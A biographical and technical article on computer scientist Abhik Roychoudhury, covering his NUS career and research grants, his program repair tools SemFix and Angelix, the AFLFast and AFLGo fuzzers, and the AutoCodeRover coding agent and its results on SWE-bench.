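# Abhik Roychoudhury: from program analysis to AI coding agents

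## Education, academic posts and research programmes in Singapore

Abhik Roychoudhury is a computer scientist and Provost's Chair Professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where he has worked since 2001. He leads the NUS Trustworthy and Secure Software group, which studies how to find and repair software faults automatically. Its best-known results are in automated program repair, in which a tool writes the fix for a bug, and in fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. The group also built AutoCodeRover, an AI system for software work. The group reports that AutoCodeRover became a start-up, which Sonar bought in February 2025.

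This work has become more important because AI models now write a large share of new code, which people or tools must check. In a statement for NUS's University Research Recognition Award, which he received in 2026, Roychoudhury argues that this checking depends on accurately capturing what the code is meant to do.

A few terms recur throughout his career. *Program analysis* means using a tool to work out what a program does or can do from its code or its runs. A *specification* states what a program, or a part of it, is supposed to do; Roychoudhury often calls this the intent. For a routine that sorts a list, the specification might be that the output holds the same items as the input, in ascending order. A test checks this for one list, while *formal verification* proves it mathematically for every list. A *patch* is a change to a program's code, usually to fix a bug. A *coding agent* is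 a program that lets a large language model (an AI model, trained on text, that can write prose and code) choose and use tools, such as search and testing, to carry out a software task.

### Jadavpur and Stony Brook

Roychoudhury received his B.E. in computer science and engineering from Jadavpur University in India in 1995. According to his 2021 curriculum vitae, his dissertation there was in pure graph theory, on splitting the points of a planar network into as few groups as possible so that no group contains a loop. He then moved to the State University of New York at Stony Brook, where he earned an M.S. in 1997 and a Ph.D. in 2000. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Abhik Roychoudhury* entry lists I. V. Ramakrishnan and C. R. Ramakrishnan as his doctoral advisers, and C. R. Ramakrishnan (2024) includes Roychoudhury among his doctoral students.

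The thesis, "Program Transformations for Verifying Parameterized Systems", is on formal verification. Stony Brook University's page *Verification of parameterized systems by induction* defines a parameterized system as an infinite family of finite-state systems. The standard example is a ring of *n* computers that pass a token around, where only the holder of the token may act. Each value of *n* gives a different system, and a designer wants to know that the protocol works for all of them.

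Model checking, the usual automatic method, explores every state that a system can reach. It can check a system of three computers, or thirty if there are not too many states, but it never finishes with an infinite family of systems. A proof by hand can cover every size at once, but a person has to find the right argument. The general problem is undecidable, so any automatic prover will fail on some systems. The thesis aimed to automate as many of these proofs as possible by combining model checking steps with deductive steps.

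A toy case shows how this goes. Take a row of *n* cells with a token in the last one, and a rule that moves the token one cell to the left at each step. The claim is that the token always reaches the first cell. Write a row as a list, with 1 for the cell that holds the token and 0 for an empty cell, and define three predicates:

- *start(x)* holds if *x* is a legal starting row. The row [1] is legal, and so is any row made by putting a 0 in front of a legal one.
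- *arrives(x)* holds if the token, starting from *x*, eventually reaches the first cell.
- *both(x)* holds if *start(x)* and *arrives(x)* both hold.

If *both* and *start* are true of exactly the same rows, the claim holds for every *n*. To show this, the prover rewrites the definition of *both*. It first unfolds *both*, replacing the predicate with its definition, much as a model checker takes a step. This settles the row [1], where the token is already at the front. For a longer row, a 0 followed by *x*, two conditions remain: *start(x)*, and that the token arrives at the front of the longer row. The token gets there by reaching the front of *x* and then moving once more, so the second condition is equivalent to *arrives(x)*. Together, *start(x)* and *arrives(x)* are the definition of *both(x)*, so the prover replaces them with *both(x)*, a step called folding. In the new definition, *both*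 holds for [1], and for a 0 followed by *x* whenever it holds for *x*. The definition of *start* has the same form, so the two predicates are equivalent. This is a proof by induction, in which folding identifies the induction hypothesis.

*Unfold/Fold Transformations for Automated Verification of Parameterized Concurrent Systems*, a 2004 chapter by Roychoudhury and Ramakrishnan, describes a prover that works this way. The prover automatically proved various safety properties of cache coherence protocols, which keep the copies of data in a multiprocessor consistent, and of a locking protocol for Java from Sun Microsystems.

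### From assistant professor to Provost's Chair

Roychoudhury joined the NUS School of Computing as an assistant professor in January 2001. He became an associate professor in July 2007, a full professor in July 2014 and Provost's Chair Professor in January 2020. The chair was initially a three-year appointment, and he still holds it. Between 2011 and 2016 he ran graduate studies at the school, first as assistant dean and then as vice dean, with responsibility for about 500 students as vice dean. He introduced undergraduate courses in software testing and software security.

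Roychoudhury's NUS award statement describes two decades spent pursuing a single vision, trusted automatic programming, but his publications from the 2000s range more widely. Many concern embedded software, the code inside devices such as cars and medical equipment, and much of this work is about timing. An airbag controller, for example, fails if it computes the right answer too late. Engineers therefore need a bound on a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run. They cannot get one just by timing test runs, because the tests may never include the slowest combination of inputs and hardware conditions.

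Chronos, which Roychoudhury built with Xianfeng Li, Yun Liang and Tulika Mitra, estimates the bound on a C program's running time from its code and a model of the processor. The processor is the difficult part because modern chips keep recent data in caches, guess which way a branch will go and execute instructions out of order, and these features interact. A delay in one place can shorten the whole run, so an analyst cannot simply assume the worst at each instruction and add up the times. By 2021, more than 100 research groups in 16 countries used Chronos, according to Roychoudhury.

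His other main line of research was debugging. JSlice, which came out of work with his doctoral student Tao Wang, performs dynamic slicing on Java programs. A dynamic slice contains the instructions that influenced a wrong value in a particular run of a program, so the programmer can ignore the rest. Slicing requires a record of the run, which soon grows very large, so Wang and Roychoudhury worked on slicing from compressed records. JSlice won a silver prize in Singapore's Tan Kah Kee Young Inventors' Award in 2008. In 2009 Roychoudhury combined his two lines of research in a textbook, *Embedded Systems and Software Validation*. Universities in at least six countries adopted it, and it also appeared in Chinese.

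The debugging work led more directly to his later research. Around 2009 his group turned to regressions, bugs that appear when somebody changes a program that used to work. The old version serves as a partial specification, because the new version should still do whatever the old one did correctly. A tool that can identify how the new version departs from that behaviour is already partway to proposing a fix.

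### The research programmes

In 2004 the government research agency A*STAR gave him his first Singapore grant for debugging, worth $362,000 over three years. From 2015 his grants were much larger and came mainly from the National Research Foundation (NRF), which funds research priorities for the Singapore government and helped to launch a national cybersecurity research programme in 2013.

| Programme | Years | Budget | Main funder | Roychoudhury's role |
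|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSUNAMi | 2015–20 | S$6.1 million | NRF | Lead investigator |
| Singapore Cybersecurity Consortium | 2016–22 | S$4.8 million | NRF, with NUS support | Lead investigator and committee chairman |
| National Satellite of Excellence in Trustworthy Software Systems | 2019–23 | S$12 million | NRF | Director |
| DesCartes | 2021–26 | S$56 million in all | NRF, with partners' contributions | Co-director |
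| Automated Program Repair | 2022–27 | S$7.1 million to S$7.5 million | Ministry of Education | Lead investigator |
| Fuzz Testing | 2023–27 | S$6.7 million | NRF | Lead investigator |

Most of these figures come from Roychoudhury's 2021 CV and a shorter, later one. Both use a plain dollar sign, but the currency is almost certainly the Singapore dollar, because the 2021 CV labels American sums and official descriptions list the same amounts in Singapore dollars for the Satellite and the fuzz testing programme. The programmes total about S$37 million, excluding DesCartes, where he is one of several leaders.

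TSUNAMi is short for "Trustworthy systems from un-trusted component amalgamations". Organisations assemble much of their software from bought components, often without access to the source code, and the project studied how to build a trustworthy system from untrusted parts. NUS divided the work into four packages: analysing compiled components, hardening them against attack, verifying the protocols between them, and protecting the sensitive data they handle. Security testers receive millions of crash reports a year, of which perhaps 1% point to a seriously exploitable flaw, so in the first package the team planned to group crashes by cause, pick out the dangerous ones and generate simple fixes.

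The project produced several fuzzing tools, including AFLSmart, which had found 42 previously unknown vulnerabilities by November 2018, according to project news published by NUS. In the same news, NUS credits TSUNAMi with some of the ideas behind Zilliqa, a blockchain company launched in 2017. Roychoudhury's publications do not include the paper behind Zilliqa, so this was an achievement of the centre he led more than of his own research.

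The Singapore Cybersecurity Consortium was meant to move research from universities into companies. It offered its members talks, training and seed grants for joint projects. At its launch in September 2016, Roychoudhury said he hoped to make it easier for companies in Singapore to adopt new security technology (press release, *Two new national-level consortia in cybersecurity and synthetic biology*, 2016).

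Accounts of the consortium's size differ. The launch release gives 14 founding companies, and NRF Singapore's *Singapore Cybersecurity Consortium* page names them, including the telecoms firms Singtel and StarHub and the bank Standard Chartered. The membership evidently grew after the launch. Roychoudhury's 2021 CV gives 25 companies in two places and about 40 "currently" in a third, and his later CV gives 25 again. The CVs do not explain the difference, but 25 may be an older count that he carried forward, or it may leave out some kinds of member.

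Six projects received close to S$0.6 million from a 2017 seed grant call, including one to identify internet-connected devices without exposing their owners' privacy, according to Strategic Study India's *National Cybersecurity R&D Programme* (2019). Roychoudhury told an industry day in December 2020 that companies had commercialised technologies from such partnerships and that national institutes were using them, as reported in Asian Scientist's *Innovating For A Cybersecure Singapore*. This is the organiser's own assessment, given without figures for sales or use.

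**The National Satellite of Excellence in Trustworthy Software Systems** was the largest programme Roychoudhury directed. NRF set it up in 2018, with Liu Yang of Nanyang Technological University as co-leader, and Roychoudhury dates his directorship from January 2019. The programme aimed to develop tools and procedures for certifying that embedded software functions correctly, does not crash, withstands malicious inputs and does not leak information through side channels such as timing.

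NSoE-TSS's *National Satellite of Excellence in Trustworthy Software Systems* (2021) lists many tools that the programme had produced by May 2021. The most mature was E9Patch, which modifies compiled programs without their source code. This is hard because inserting an instruction shifts the later ones, so jumps from elsewhere in the program land in the wrong place. Many tools first try to reconstruct every route through the program, and make mistakes on large programs. E9Patch leaves the other instructions where they are and diverts execution to new code stored elsewhere, so it does not need to know the routes. It works on programs as large as the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

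TimeMachine tests Android apps by saving promising states of an app and returning to them, whereas older tools had to start again. It reached more code and found more crashes than two leading competitors. The Satellite also funded other teams in Singapore, one of which found bugs in compilers for Java and for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The Satellite rated E9Patch at 7 or above on the nine-step technology readiness scale and most of the others at 3 to 5, which means research prototypes.

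The same document identifies the lack of specifications as a key difficulty in building trustworthy software. The two later grants address that difficulty, one through program repair and the other through fuzz testing. The program repair grant funds research on fixing errors and vulnerabilities automatically, with Ilya Sergey and Chin Wei Ngan of NUS as co-investigators. NUS Computing reported its value as about S$7.1 million when the ministry awarded it, while Roychoudhury's later CV lists $7.5 million. The fuzz testing grant runs from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2027, with partners at Google, the Swiss university EPFL and the Max Planck Institute, according to NUS Computing's *Provost’s Chair Professor Abhik Roychoudhury and collaborators awarded NRF National Cybersecurity R&D* (2023). Both grants are still running. NUS also scheduled a summer school on fuzzing for May 2026. A newer S$10 million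 programme, AI for Program Reasoning, covers checking AI-generated code. NUS says Roychoudhury co-leads it with Cristian Cadar of Imperial College London.

**DesCartes**, which differs from the other programmes, develops "hybrid AI" for cities, meaning methods that combine machine learning with models from physics and engineering. The French research centre CNRS runs it in Singapore under the engineer Francisco Chinesta. *Leading CNRS project on hybrid AI launched in Singapore* (CNRS News, 2021) gives balancing an electricity network and managing delivery-drone traffic as examples, and reports plans for about 30 doctoral students and 50 postdoctoral researchers. The total budget is S$56 million according to NTU's *New S$56 million hybrid AI programme* (2021), about the same as CNRS's figure of €35 million. Roychoudhury's CV gives the figure as $25 million, which is probably the part that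 NRF pays. *CNRS@CREATE-HTX Research Partnership Advances Hybrid AI and Real-Time Modeling* (French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore) describes one outcome, an agreement with HTX, the technology agency for Singapore's police and other home security services, on tools for modelling and simulating the city.

His NUS Computing staff page, which has news from as recently as June 2026, lists two current posts at the university: Provost's Chair Professor and Co-Director (Singapore) of DesCartes. The DesCartes listing may be out of date. Jean Moulin Lyon 3 University, one of the French partners, expected the programme to start in October 2021 and last five years, which would have taken it to October 2026. It is unclear whether the partners have extended it.

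### Conferences, journals and honours

Software engineering researchers publish much of their important work at conferences, so the people who chair them influence what the field counts as good research. Roychoudhury has chaired three of the main ones. He was programme chair of the testing conference ISSTA in 2016 and general chair of FSE, the conference on the foundations of software engineering, in Singapore in 2022. He and Margaret-Anne Storey were programme chairs of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Lisbon in 2024, which accepted 234 of about 1,050 submissions and involved more than 200 reviewers, according to the NUS Trustworthy and Secure Software group's *Fuzz Testing* page. His term as chair of the FSE steering committee runs from 2023 to 2029. Since 2025 he has also been editor-in-chief of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM),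 a leading journal of the field.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, named him one of 55 Fellows in its class of 2024. Intelligent CIO's *2024 ACM Fellows recognized for transformative contributions* reprints his citation: "For contributions to software testing and analysis, including automated program repair and fuzz testing." The citation does not mention Chronos or the embedded work, on which he spent much of his first decade in Singapore.

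NUS gave him its first Outstanding Graduate Mentor Award in the same year. NUS's *Citation for Professor Abhik Roychoudhury* credits him with 12 doctoral graduates from eight countries. His 2021 CV lists 14 theses, five of them jointly supervised, so the university probably did not count all of those five. In 2026 he received the university's research award and joined the first class of the Software Engineering Academy, which ACM's special interest group on software engineering, SIGSOFT, created for its fiftieth anniversary. NUS Computing's *Prof Abhik Roychoudhury Inducted into Inaugural Class* traces the work behind his induction to SemFix, a 2013 paper on program repair.

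## Program repair and fuzz testing before large language models

An earlier version of a program helps only with regressions, and many bugs are there from the start. But most projects have tests, and Roychoudhury's group built repair tools that use them to infer what faulty code should have done, then write code that does it. Roychoudhury's 2021 CV contrasts this approach, inferring a specification, with treating repair as a search.

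### SemFix

GenProg, then a leading repair tool for general programs, searches for a fix by deleting, inserting and replacing statements, reusing code from elsewhere in the same program, until a variant passes every test. It is unlikely to succeed if the right expression does not already appear in the program.

Nguyen, Qi and colleagues (2013), in *SemFix*, instead derive what the missing expression must compute and then construct it. Their example comes from software that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A faulty line sets the variable `bias` to `down_sep`, when it should be `up_sep + 100`. The program then returns 1 if `bias` is greater than `down_sep`, and 0 otherwise. It fails two of its five tests. SemFix repairs it in three steps:

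1. **Locate the fault.** SemFix gives each line a suspicion score. It takes the share of failing tests that run the line, and divides this by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that run it. Both failing tests run the faulty line, as does one of the three passing tests, so its score is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, the highest in the program.
2. **Derive what the line must return.** SemFix runs each test normally up to the suspect line and replaces the line's result with an unknown, X. It continues by *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values and collects the logical conditions for each path. In one failing test `down_sep` is 110 and the right answer is 1, so X must be greater than 110. The other two tests that reach the line require X to be at most 100 and greater than 60.
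3. **Synthesise an expression.** SemFix tries simple expressions first. No constant can be both above 110 and at most 100, so it allows one plus sign. A constraint solver then finds `up_sep + 100`, which gives 111, 100 and 80 in the three tests, as required.

Symbolic execution usually treats all of a program's inputs as unknowns, and the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. SemFix limits the unknowns to the result of one line. It took the idea of looking for a value that would make a failing test pass from "angelic debugging", which Satish Chandra of IBM Research and others published in 2011. Chandra also co-wrote the SemFix paper. SemFix uses KLEE, an engine by Cristian Cadar and two colleagues, for symbolic execution. Cadar and Roychoudhury also co-wrote a 2021 article on fuzzing.

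Nguyen and colleagues compared SemFix with GenProg on 90 faulty versions of five programs, with 50 tests and a four-minute limit for each version. SemFix repaired 48 and GenProg 16. Of the 14 versions with a wrong arithmetic expression, SemFix repaired 6 and GenProg none, which fits GenProg's reliance on existing code. But researchers had planted all these bugs, and 34 of SemFix's 48 repairs were to versions of a collision-avoidance program of only 135 lines. On nine real bugs in GNU Coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools, SemFix and GenProg each repaired four. SemFix took 3.8 minutes on average and GenProg 6.

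SemFix's second author, Dawei Qi, was a doctoral student of Roychoudhury's and wrote his thesis on regressions. SemFix appeared at ICSE in 2013 and won the conference's Most Influential Paper Award in 2023.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

In his slides *Agentic AI for Software*, Roychoudhury (2026) explains the method with a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths. The program fails two of six tests, those for the isosceles triangle (3,2,2) and the scalene triangle (2,3,4). Let *f* be the condition under which it answers "isosceles". The tests require *f*(2,2,3), *f*(2,3,2) and *f*(3,2,2) to be true and *f*(2,3,4) to be false. The repair is `(a == b || b == c || c == a)`, which is true when any two sides are equal.

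Other conditions also satisfy these tests. With `a + b + c == 7`, an example not from the slides, the program would pass because the sides of the three isosceles triangles each add up to 7 and those of the scalene one add up to 9. But it would fail to recognise (5,5,3) as isosceles, because those sides add up to 13. Trying simple expressions first, as SemFix does, does not solve the problem, because `c < 4` also fits all four requirements and is simpler than the correct repair.

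An *overfitting patch* passes the available tests but is still wrong. Any repair tool that relies only on tests to specify the intended behavior can produce one, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. SemFix repaired 56 of the 90 faulty versions with 10 tests each, but only 48 with 50 tests each. Nguyen and colleagues take this drop as a sign that some repairs made with few tests would fail additional tests.

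### Angelix

SemFix could change only one line, and at least 15 of its 42 failures needed changes to more than one. In *Angelix* (2016), Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury removed this limit and also tried to produce better patches. Sergey Mechtaev was Roychoudhury's doctoral student, and Jooyong Yi was a postdoctoral researcher in the group.

Repairing several places at once is hard because a change in one place affects what happens at the next. In one Coreutils bug, the program crashed when it requested memory while a variable was zero. The developer changed the program to request memory only if the variable was not zero. For this to work, the developer also had to remove an earlier statement that could overwrite the variable.

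Angelix replaces each suspicious expression with an unknown and looks for runs that pass each test. For every such run, it records the value each unknown took and the values of the program's variables at that moment. Mechtaev and colleagues call this record an "angelic forest". A solver then looks for expressions that reproduce one of the recorded runs for each test. In the Coreutils case, Angelix made the condition on the earlier statement always false and added a check for zero before the memory request. Together, these changes have the same effect as the developer's fix.

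The group's previous tool, DirectFix, could also repair several places, but it translated the whole program into logic, which is impractical for large programs. Angelix uses an angelic forest, whose size does not depend on the size of the program, so it could repair Wireshark, a network analysis program with 2.8 million lines of code.

To reduce overfitting, Angelix picks the patch that changes the original code least. A bug in the image library LibTIFF shows why this can help. The program checked whether a count was greater than 1, and both the developer and Angelix changed the 1 to a 2. SPR, a search-based tool from 2015, instead added a clause that is never true, so the code under that condition could never run, and the tests passed because the faulty feature was gone.

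Mechtaev and colleagues compared the tools on 82 bugs in five large programs:

| Tool | Bugs repaired | Repairs equivalent to the developer's | Repairs that delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 28 | 10 | 6 (21%) |
| SPR | 31 | 11 | 13 (42%) |
| GenProg | 11 | 1 | Not counted in this comparison |

Angelix deleted functionality half as often as SPR, but the two tools' repairs matched the developer's at about the same rate. By that standard, 18 of Angelix's 28 patches were wrong, so a programmer would still have to check every one. Angelix also repaired five bugs that needed changes in several places, two among the 82 and three in Coreutils.

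Angelix also repaired Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. An attacker could send a server a short message labelled as a long one, and the server would reply with whatever private data lay next to the message in its memory. Angelix added a length check that sets the same limit as the official fix. However, the researchers helped by adding four tests for cases that the existing ones missed.

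Two other doctoral students worked on the quality of patches. Shin Hwei Tan wrote her 2018 thesis on designing repair operators, the kinds of edit a tool may make, and Xiang Gao submitted a thesis on overfitting in 2021. Mechtaev's thesis won an outstanding dissertation award from SIGSOFT. By 2021 he was a lecturer at University College London and Tan was an assistant professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China. The group also studied using repair tools to grade programming assignments and give students feedback.

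### AFLFast

Symbolic execution can also find bugs, because solving the conditions for a path yields an input that makes the program follow that path. Roychoudhury received the IEEE New Directions Award in 2022 for his contributions to symbolic execution, according to NUS. By then, though, some of his group's best-known work was on fuzzing, an alternative that can try thousands of inputs in the time symbolic execution takes to produce one.

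The leading fuzzer in the mid-2010s was American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), by Michal Zalewski of Google. AFL is a *greybox* fuzzer, meaning it gets light feedback on which parts of the code each input reaches. It makes small random changes to sample inputs, called seeds. If a changed input reaches new code, AFL keeps it as another seed.

In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (2016), Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury found that most of the inputs generated by the fuzzer AFL followed the same few paths through a program, often the ones that reject invalid files. In a ten-minute run on one program, 10% of the paths each received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, while 30% received only one.

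They modelled this as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a path through the program, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that changing a seed that follows path *i* produces an input that follows path *j*. On average it takes 1/p<sub>ij</sub> attempts to get from *i* to *j*.

Their toy program reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". Each attempt replaces one randomly chosen character with one of 256 possible characters. If the current word starts with "b" but not "ba", the chance of getting the "a" right is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. Reaching the crash takes four such steps, so about 4,100 attempts should be enough if the fuzzer moves on as soon as it makes progress. A fuzzer that always makes 65,536 attempts on a seed needs about 262,000. Guessing whole words at random would take about 4.3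 billion attempts.

A real fuzzer does not know these probabilities. AFLFast, the group's extension of AFL, approximates the right number of attempts with a *power schedule*:

```
p(i) = min( (α(i) / β) × 2^s(i) / f(i),  M )
```

Here *p(i)* is the number of new inputs to make from the seed on path *i*, and *α(i)* is the number that AFL would have made. The constant *β* keeps the first attempts short, and *M* is an upper limit. The schedule depends mainly on *s(i)*, the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, and *f(i)*, the number of inputs that have taken its path so far. Up to the limit, *p(i)* doubles each time the fuzzer returns to the seed and is inversely proportional to *f(i)*, so rarely reached paths get more attempts. AFLFast also gives priority to seeds it has seldom chosen and seeds on rare paths.

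Böhme and colleagues tested AFLFast on GNU Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. In 24-hour runs on one of these tools, it found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed in all eight of its runs. It also produced at least ten times as many "unique crashes" on two of the tools, but that measure exaggerates the difference because one fault can cause many crashes. In the tool they studied most closely, a dozen faults caused more than 1,200 unique crashes.

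Team Codejitsu, collaborators who competed in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, also tested AFL and AFLFast on 150 programs from the contest. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster than AFL on average. It found seven errors that AFL missed, and in one run AFL found four that AFLFast missed. The team put AFLFast into its automated contestant, which came second in the final by number of bugs found.

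### AFLGo

Programmers often want to test a particular piece of code, such as a recent change. Earlier tools for this mostly relied on symbolic execution. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017), by Marcel Böhme, Van-Thuan Pham and colleagues, introduced AFLGo, which uses a greybox fuzzer instead. Böhme, a former doctoral student of Roychoudhury's, was then a postdoctoral researcher in his group, and Pham finished his doctorate there that year. By 2021 Böhme was at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Pham was a lecturer at the University of Melbourne.

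AFLGo does the slow analysis once, when it compiles the program. For each block of code, it calculates the distance to the target locations along the program's calls and branches. During fuzzing, it only has to average these distances over the blocks that an input executes. It then rescales the average to get the seed's distance *d*, which is 0 for the closest seed and 1 for the furthest.

The fuzzer must not favour close seeds too early, because the shortest route to the target may be a dead end. AFLGo therefore borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that explores widely at first and gradually becomes more selective. A "temperature" *T* falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes, at a rate that the user sets. AFLGo multiplies AFL's usual number of attempts by:

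```
2^(10 × (p − 0.5)),  where p = (1 − d) × (1 − T) + 0.5 × T
```

At the start, *T* is 1, so the multiplier is 1 for every seed and AFLGo behaves like AFL. As *T* approaches 0, the multiplier rises towards 32 for the closest seeds and falls towards 1/32 for the furthest.

When the researchers aimed AFLGo at the code change that had introduced Heartbleed, it exposed the flaw in 19 minutes on average. Katch, a tool based on symbolic execution, failed to find it in 24 hours. This is weak evidence that the steering helped, because the researchers had set the temperature to fall over about 20 hours. After 19 minutes, by their formula, even the closest seeds were getting only about 18% more attempts than AFL would have given them. Most of the advantage over Katch probably came from the speed of greybox fuzzing.

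Comparisons with AFL itself are more informative. AFLGo reproduced three known crashes in the image library LibPNG three to eleven times faster than AFL. Its advantage was smaller on seven Binutils vulnerabilities, and it was slower on two of them. AFLGo and Katch also complemented each other. On a benchmark of past code changes, AFLGo reached 223 changed blocks that the existing tests had missed, Katch reached 198, and together they reached 282.

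In the study, AFLGo found 39 new bugs, 17 of which received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some came from incomplete fixes. In the XML library LibXML2, for example, developers had fixed a fault in one parser but left it in another, and AFLGo found the remaining fault when aimed at the earlier fix.

### Adoption and credit

In version 2.33b, AFL adopted "explore", a schedule from the AFLFast paper that gives each seed a small, roughly constant number of attempts, regardless of how rare its path is. In the paper's 24-hour comparison, explore did worse than every schedule except AFL's original one.

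AFL++, a widely used successor to AFL, adopted more of AFLFast. According to its documentation, its power schedules originally came from AFLFast, but its developers have since modified them and added others. The default is now "explore", and the other recommended choice is "fast", the schedule in the formula above. Fast was the default in an older version of AFL++'s *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*. NUS's statement that AFL++ uses Roychoudhury's power schedule by default is therefore broadly right, although he developed it with Böhme and Pham, and AFL++ credits Böhme with the implementation.

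NUS also states that Roychoudhury "founded research in greybox fuzzing", which goes too far because AFL came first. The AFLFast paper itself credits AFL with hundreds of important discoveries, and other researchers had already combined AFL with symbolic execution. Roychoudhury's group explained why AFL worked and where it wasted effort, and used this understanding to improve it. NUS has a stronger case for crediting him, along with his co-authors, with establishing *directed* greybox fuzzing.

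A third claim, made by NUS, is that AFLGo's techniques "now power" OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source software. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, before the AFLGo paper appeared. Böhme and colleagues found 26 of their 39 bugs by connecting AFLGo to OSS-Fuzz, but they published the connection in their own copy of the OSS-Fuzz code. In August 2023, OSS-Fuzz listed libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz as its fuzzing engines, but not AFLGo. The group's clearest link to the service is through AFLFast, by way of AFL++. Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues write in *LIBAFLGO* (2025) that directed fuzzing in general "has struggled to gain real-world adoption", partly because many of the tools still build on AFLGo and lack the speed improvements of modern fuzzers.

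## AutoCodeRover and its sale to Sonar

When Roychoudhury accepted the award for SemFix at ICSE in May 2023, other researchers kept asking him whether program analysis was finished, now that LLMs could write code from a prompt. He expected LLMs to write code, but thought that surrounding them with program analysis tools would make the code more trustworthy and cut costs by avoiding unnecessary LLM calls (NUS Computing, 2026).

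Roychoudhury's group started building AutoCodeRover on 24 October 2023, according to his slides. His doctoral students Yuntong Zhang and Haifeng Ruan led most of the work. He told them not to see code as text, and to assume that the LLM could use every available program analysis tool. A third doctoral student, Zhiyu Fan, co-wrote the first paper on the system.

The group announced AutoCodeRover on 8 April 2024. Journalists asked for interviews, but Roychoudhury declined so that the team could concentrate on the technology. The team also turned down users who asked for a Discord server where they could discuss the tool. He now considers this a mistake, because the server would have brought feedback sooner.

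Roychoudhury and members of his team also founded a start-up, with Ridwan Shariffdeen as chief executive. Sonar, which makes the code-checking tool SonarQube, approached them. Sonar (2025) announced the purchase on 19 February 2025, without giving a price. Martin Mirchev, a member of the team, later worked full time at Sonar and was first author of the paper on the resulting product.

### How the agent works

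AutoCodeRover starts from an issue, a written bug report or feature request. It has to find the relevant code in a project that may contain thousands of files. Programmers usually divide such code into classes, which group related data and functions, and call the functions inside a class its methods. AutoCodeRover searches by class and method, using a tree that represents the code's structure.

The LLM chooses the searches, and ordinary program analysis carries them out. Roychoudhury's slides describe each round with two equations:

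```
Context(i) = Search(U(i−1))
U(i) = Analysis(U(i−1), Context(i))
```

Here *U(0)* is the LLM's first understanding of the issue. In round *i*, the LLM uses its current understanding to choose searches, then revises that understanding based on the code they return. His example is a request for a change to Django, a framework for building websites. `ModelChoiceField` is a form field that lets users choose from database records, and the requested change is to include the rejected value in its error message.

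1. **Find the class.** The LLM searches for `ModelChoiceField`. The search returns a list of the class's methods without their full code, which keeps the result short. The LLM had expected the check to be in a method called `clean`, but the class has none. Two others, `validate` and `to_python`, look relevant.
2. **Read the methods.** The LLM requests the code of both. `validate` only calls the method of the same name in a more general class. `to_python` raises the error, and leaves out the rejected value.
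3. **Write the patch.** A second LLM agent receives this location and the code collected so far. It adds `% {'value': value}` to the error text, which inserts the value wherever the message has a slot for it.

Django's developers instead attached the value to the error with `params={'value': value}`, so that Django could insert it later. Both patches pass the tests.

In the full run, the LLM also looked up a related class, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, whose error message already included the rejected value, which gave it an example to follow. Roychoudhury regards this kind of structure as an implicit specification, because the way programmers divide up a task shows how they think about it. Unlike SemFix, AutoCodeRover can work without tests.

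### The first results

The usual benchmark for such agents is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and its patch must pass hidden tests. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 issues that is cheaper to run.

In *AutoCodeRover*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared their agent with two rivals. SWE-agent, developed at the same time by a Princeton group, gave an LLM commands for finding, opening and editing files. Devin was a commercial product from Cognition Labs. AutoCodeRover used GPT-4. The results below are for one attempt at each issue, with the average cost per issue where known.

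| Issues | AutoCodeRover | SWE-agent | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (300) | 19.00%, $0.43 | 18.00%, $2.51 | Not tested |
| Full SWE-bench (2,294) | 12.42%, $0.45 | 12.47%, $2.46 | Not tested |
| Devin's random sample (570) | 12.63%, $0.42 | 13.51%, $2.40 | 13.86% |

AutoCodeRover was therefore about as good as SWE-agent at roughly a sixth of the cost, which supported Roychoudhury's prediction about saving LLM calls. *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) says that AutoCodeRover reportedly outperformed Devin, but it did so only with three attempts, which raised its score to 18.77%.

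Overfitting patches remained a problem. With three attempts, AutoCodeRover passed the tests on 78 Lite issues, but the researchers judged only 51 of those patches correct. Sometimes the issue mentioned one case and the LLM fixed only that case, while the developer also fixed similar ones. Nearly all the wrong patches changed the right methods, so they could still save a programmer some searching.

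The researchers also tried giving AutoCodeRover each project's tests. It used them to rate how suspicious each method was, much as SemFix rated lines, and to check its patches. With the tests, it resolved 66 Lite issues in a single attempt at each, compared with 57 without them. But some of the tests were ones that fail until the issue is fixed, and an agent would often not have those in practice.

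### Fixed steps and simple tools

AutoCodeRover let the LLM choose what to search for and when to stop searching, but the search always came before writing a patch. Rivals challenged this compromise, some by giving the LLM more freedom and others by giving it less.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the LLM needed to decide what to do next. Their system, *Agentless*, always locates the fault, writes a repair and checks it, in that order. It resolved 32% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, the best result among open-source systems at the time, which showed that a system could do well without an autonomous agent. Comparing this with AutoCodeRover's original 19% exaggerates the gap, because AutoCodeRover was improving too. By June 2024, a version using GPT-4o had reached 18.83% on the full benchmark, up from 12.42%.

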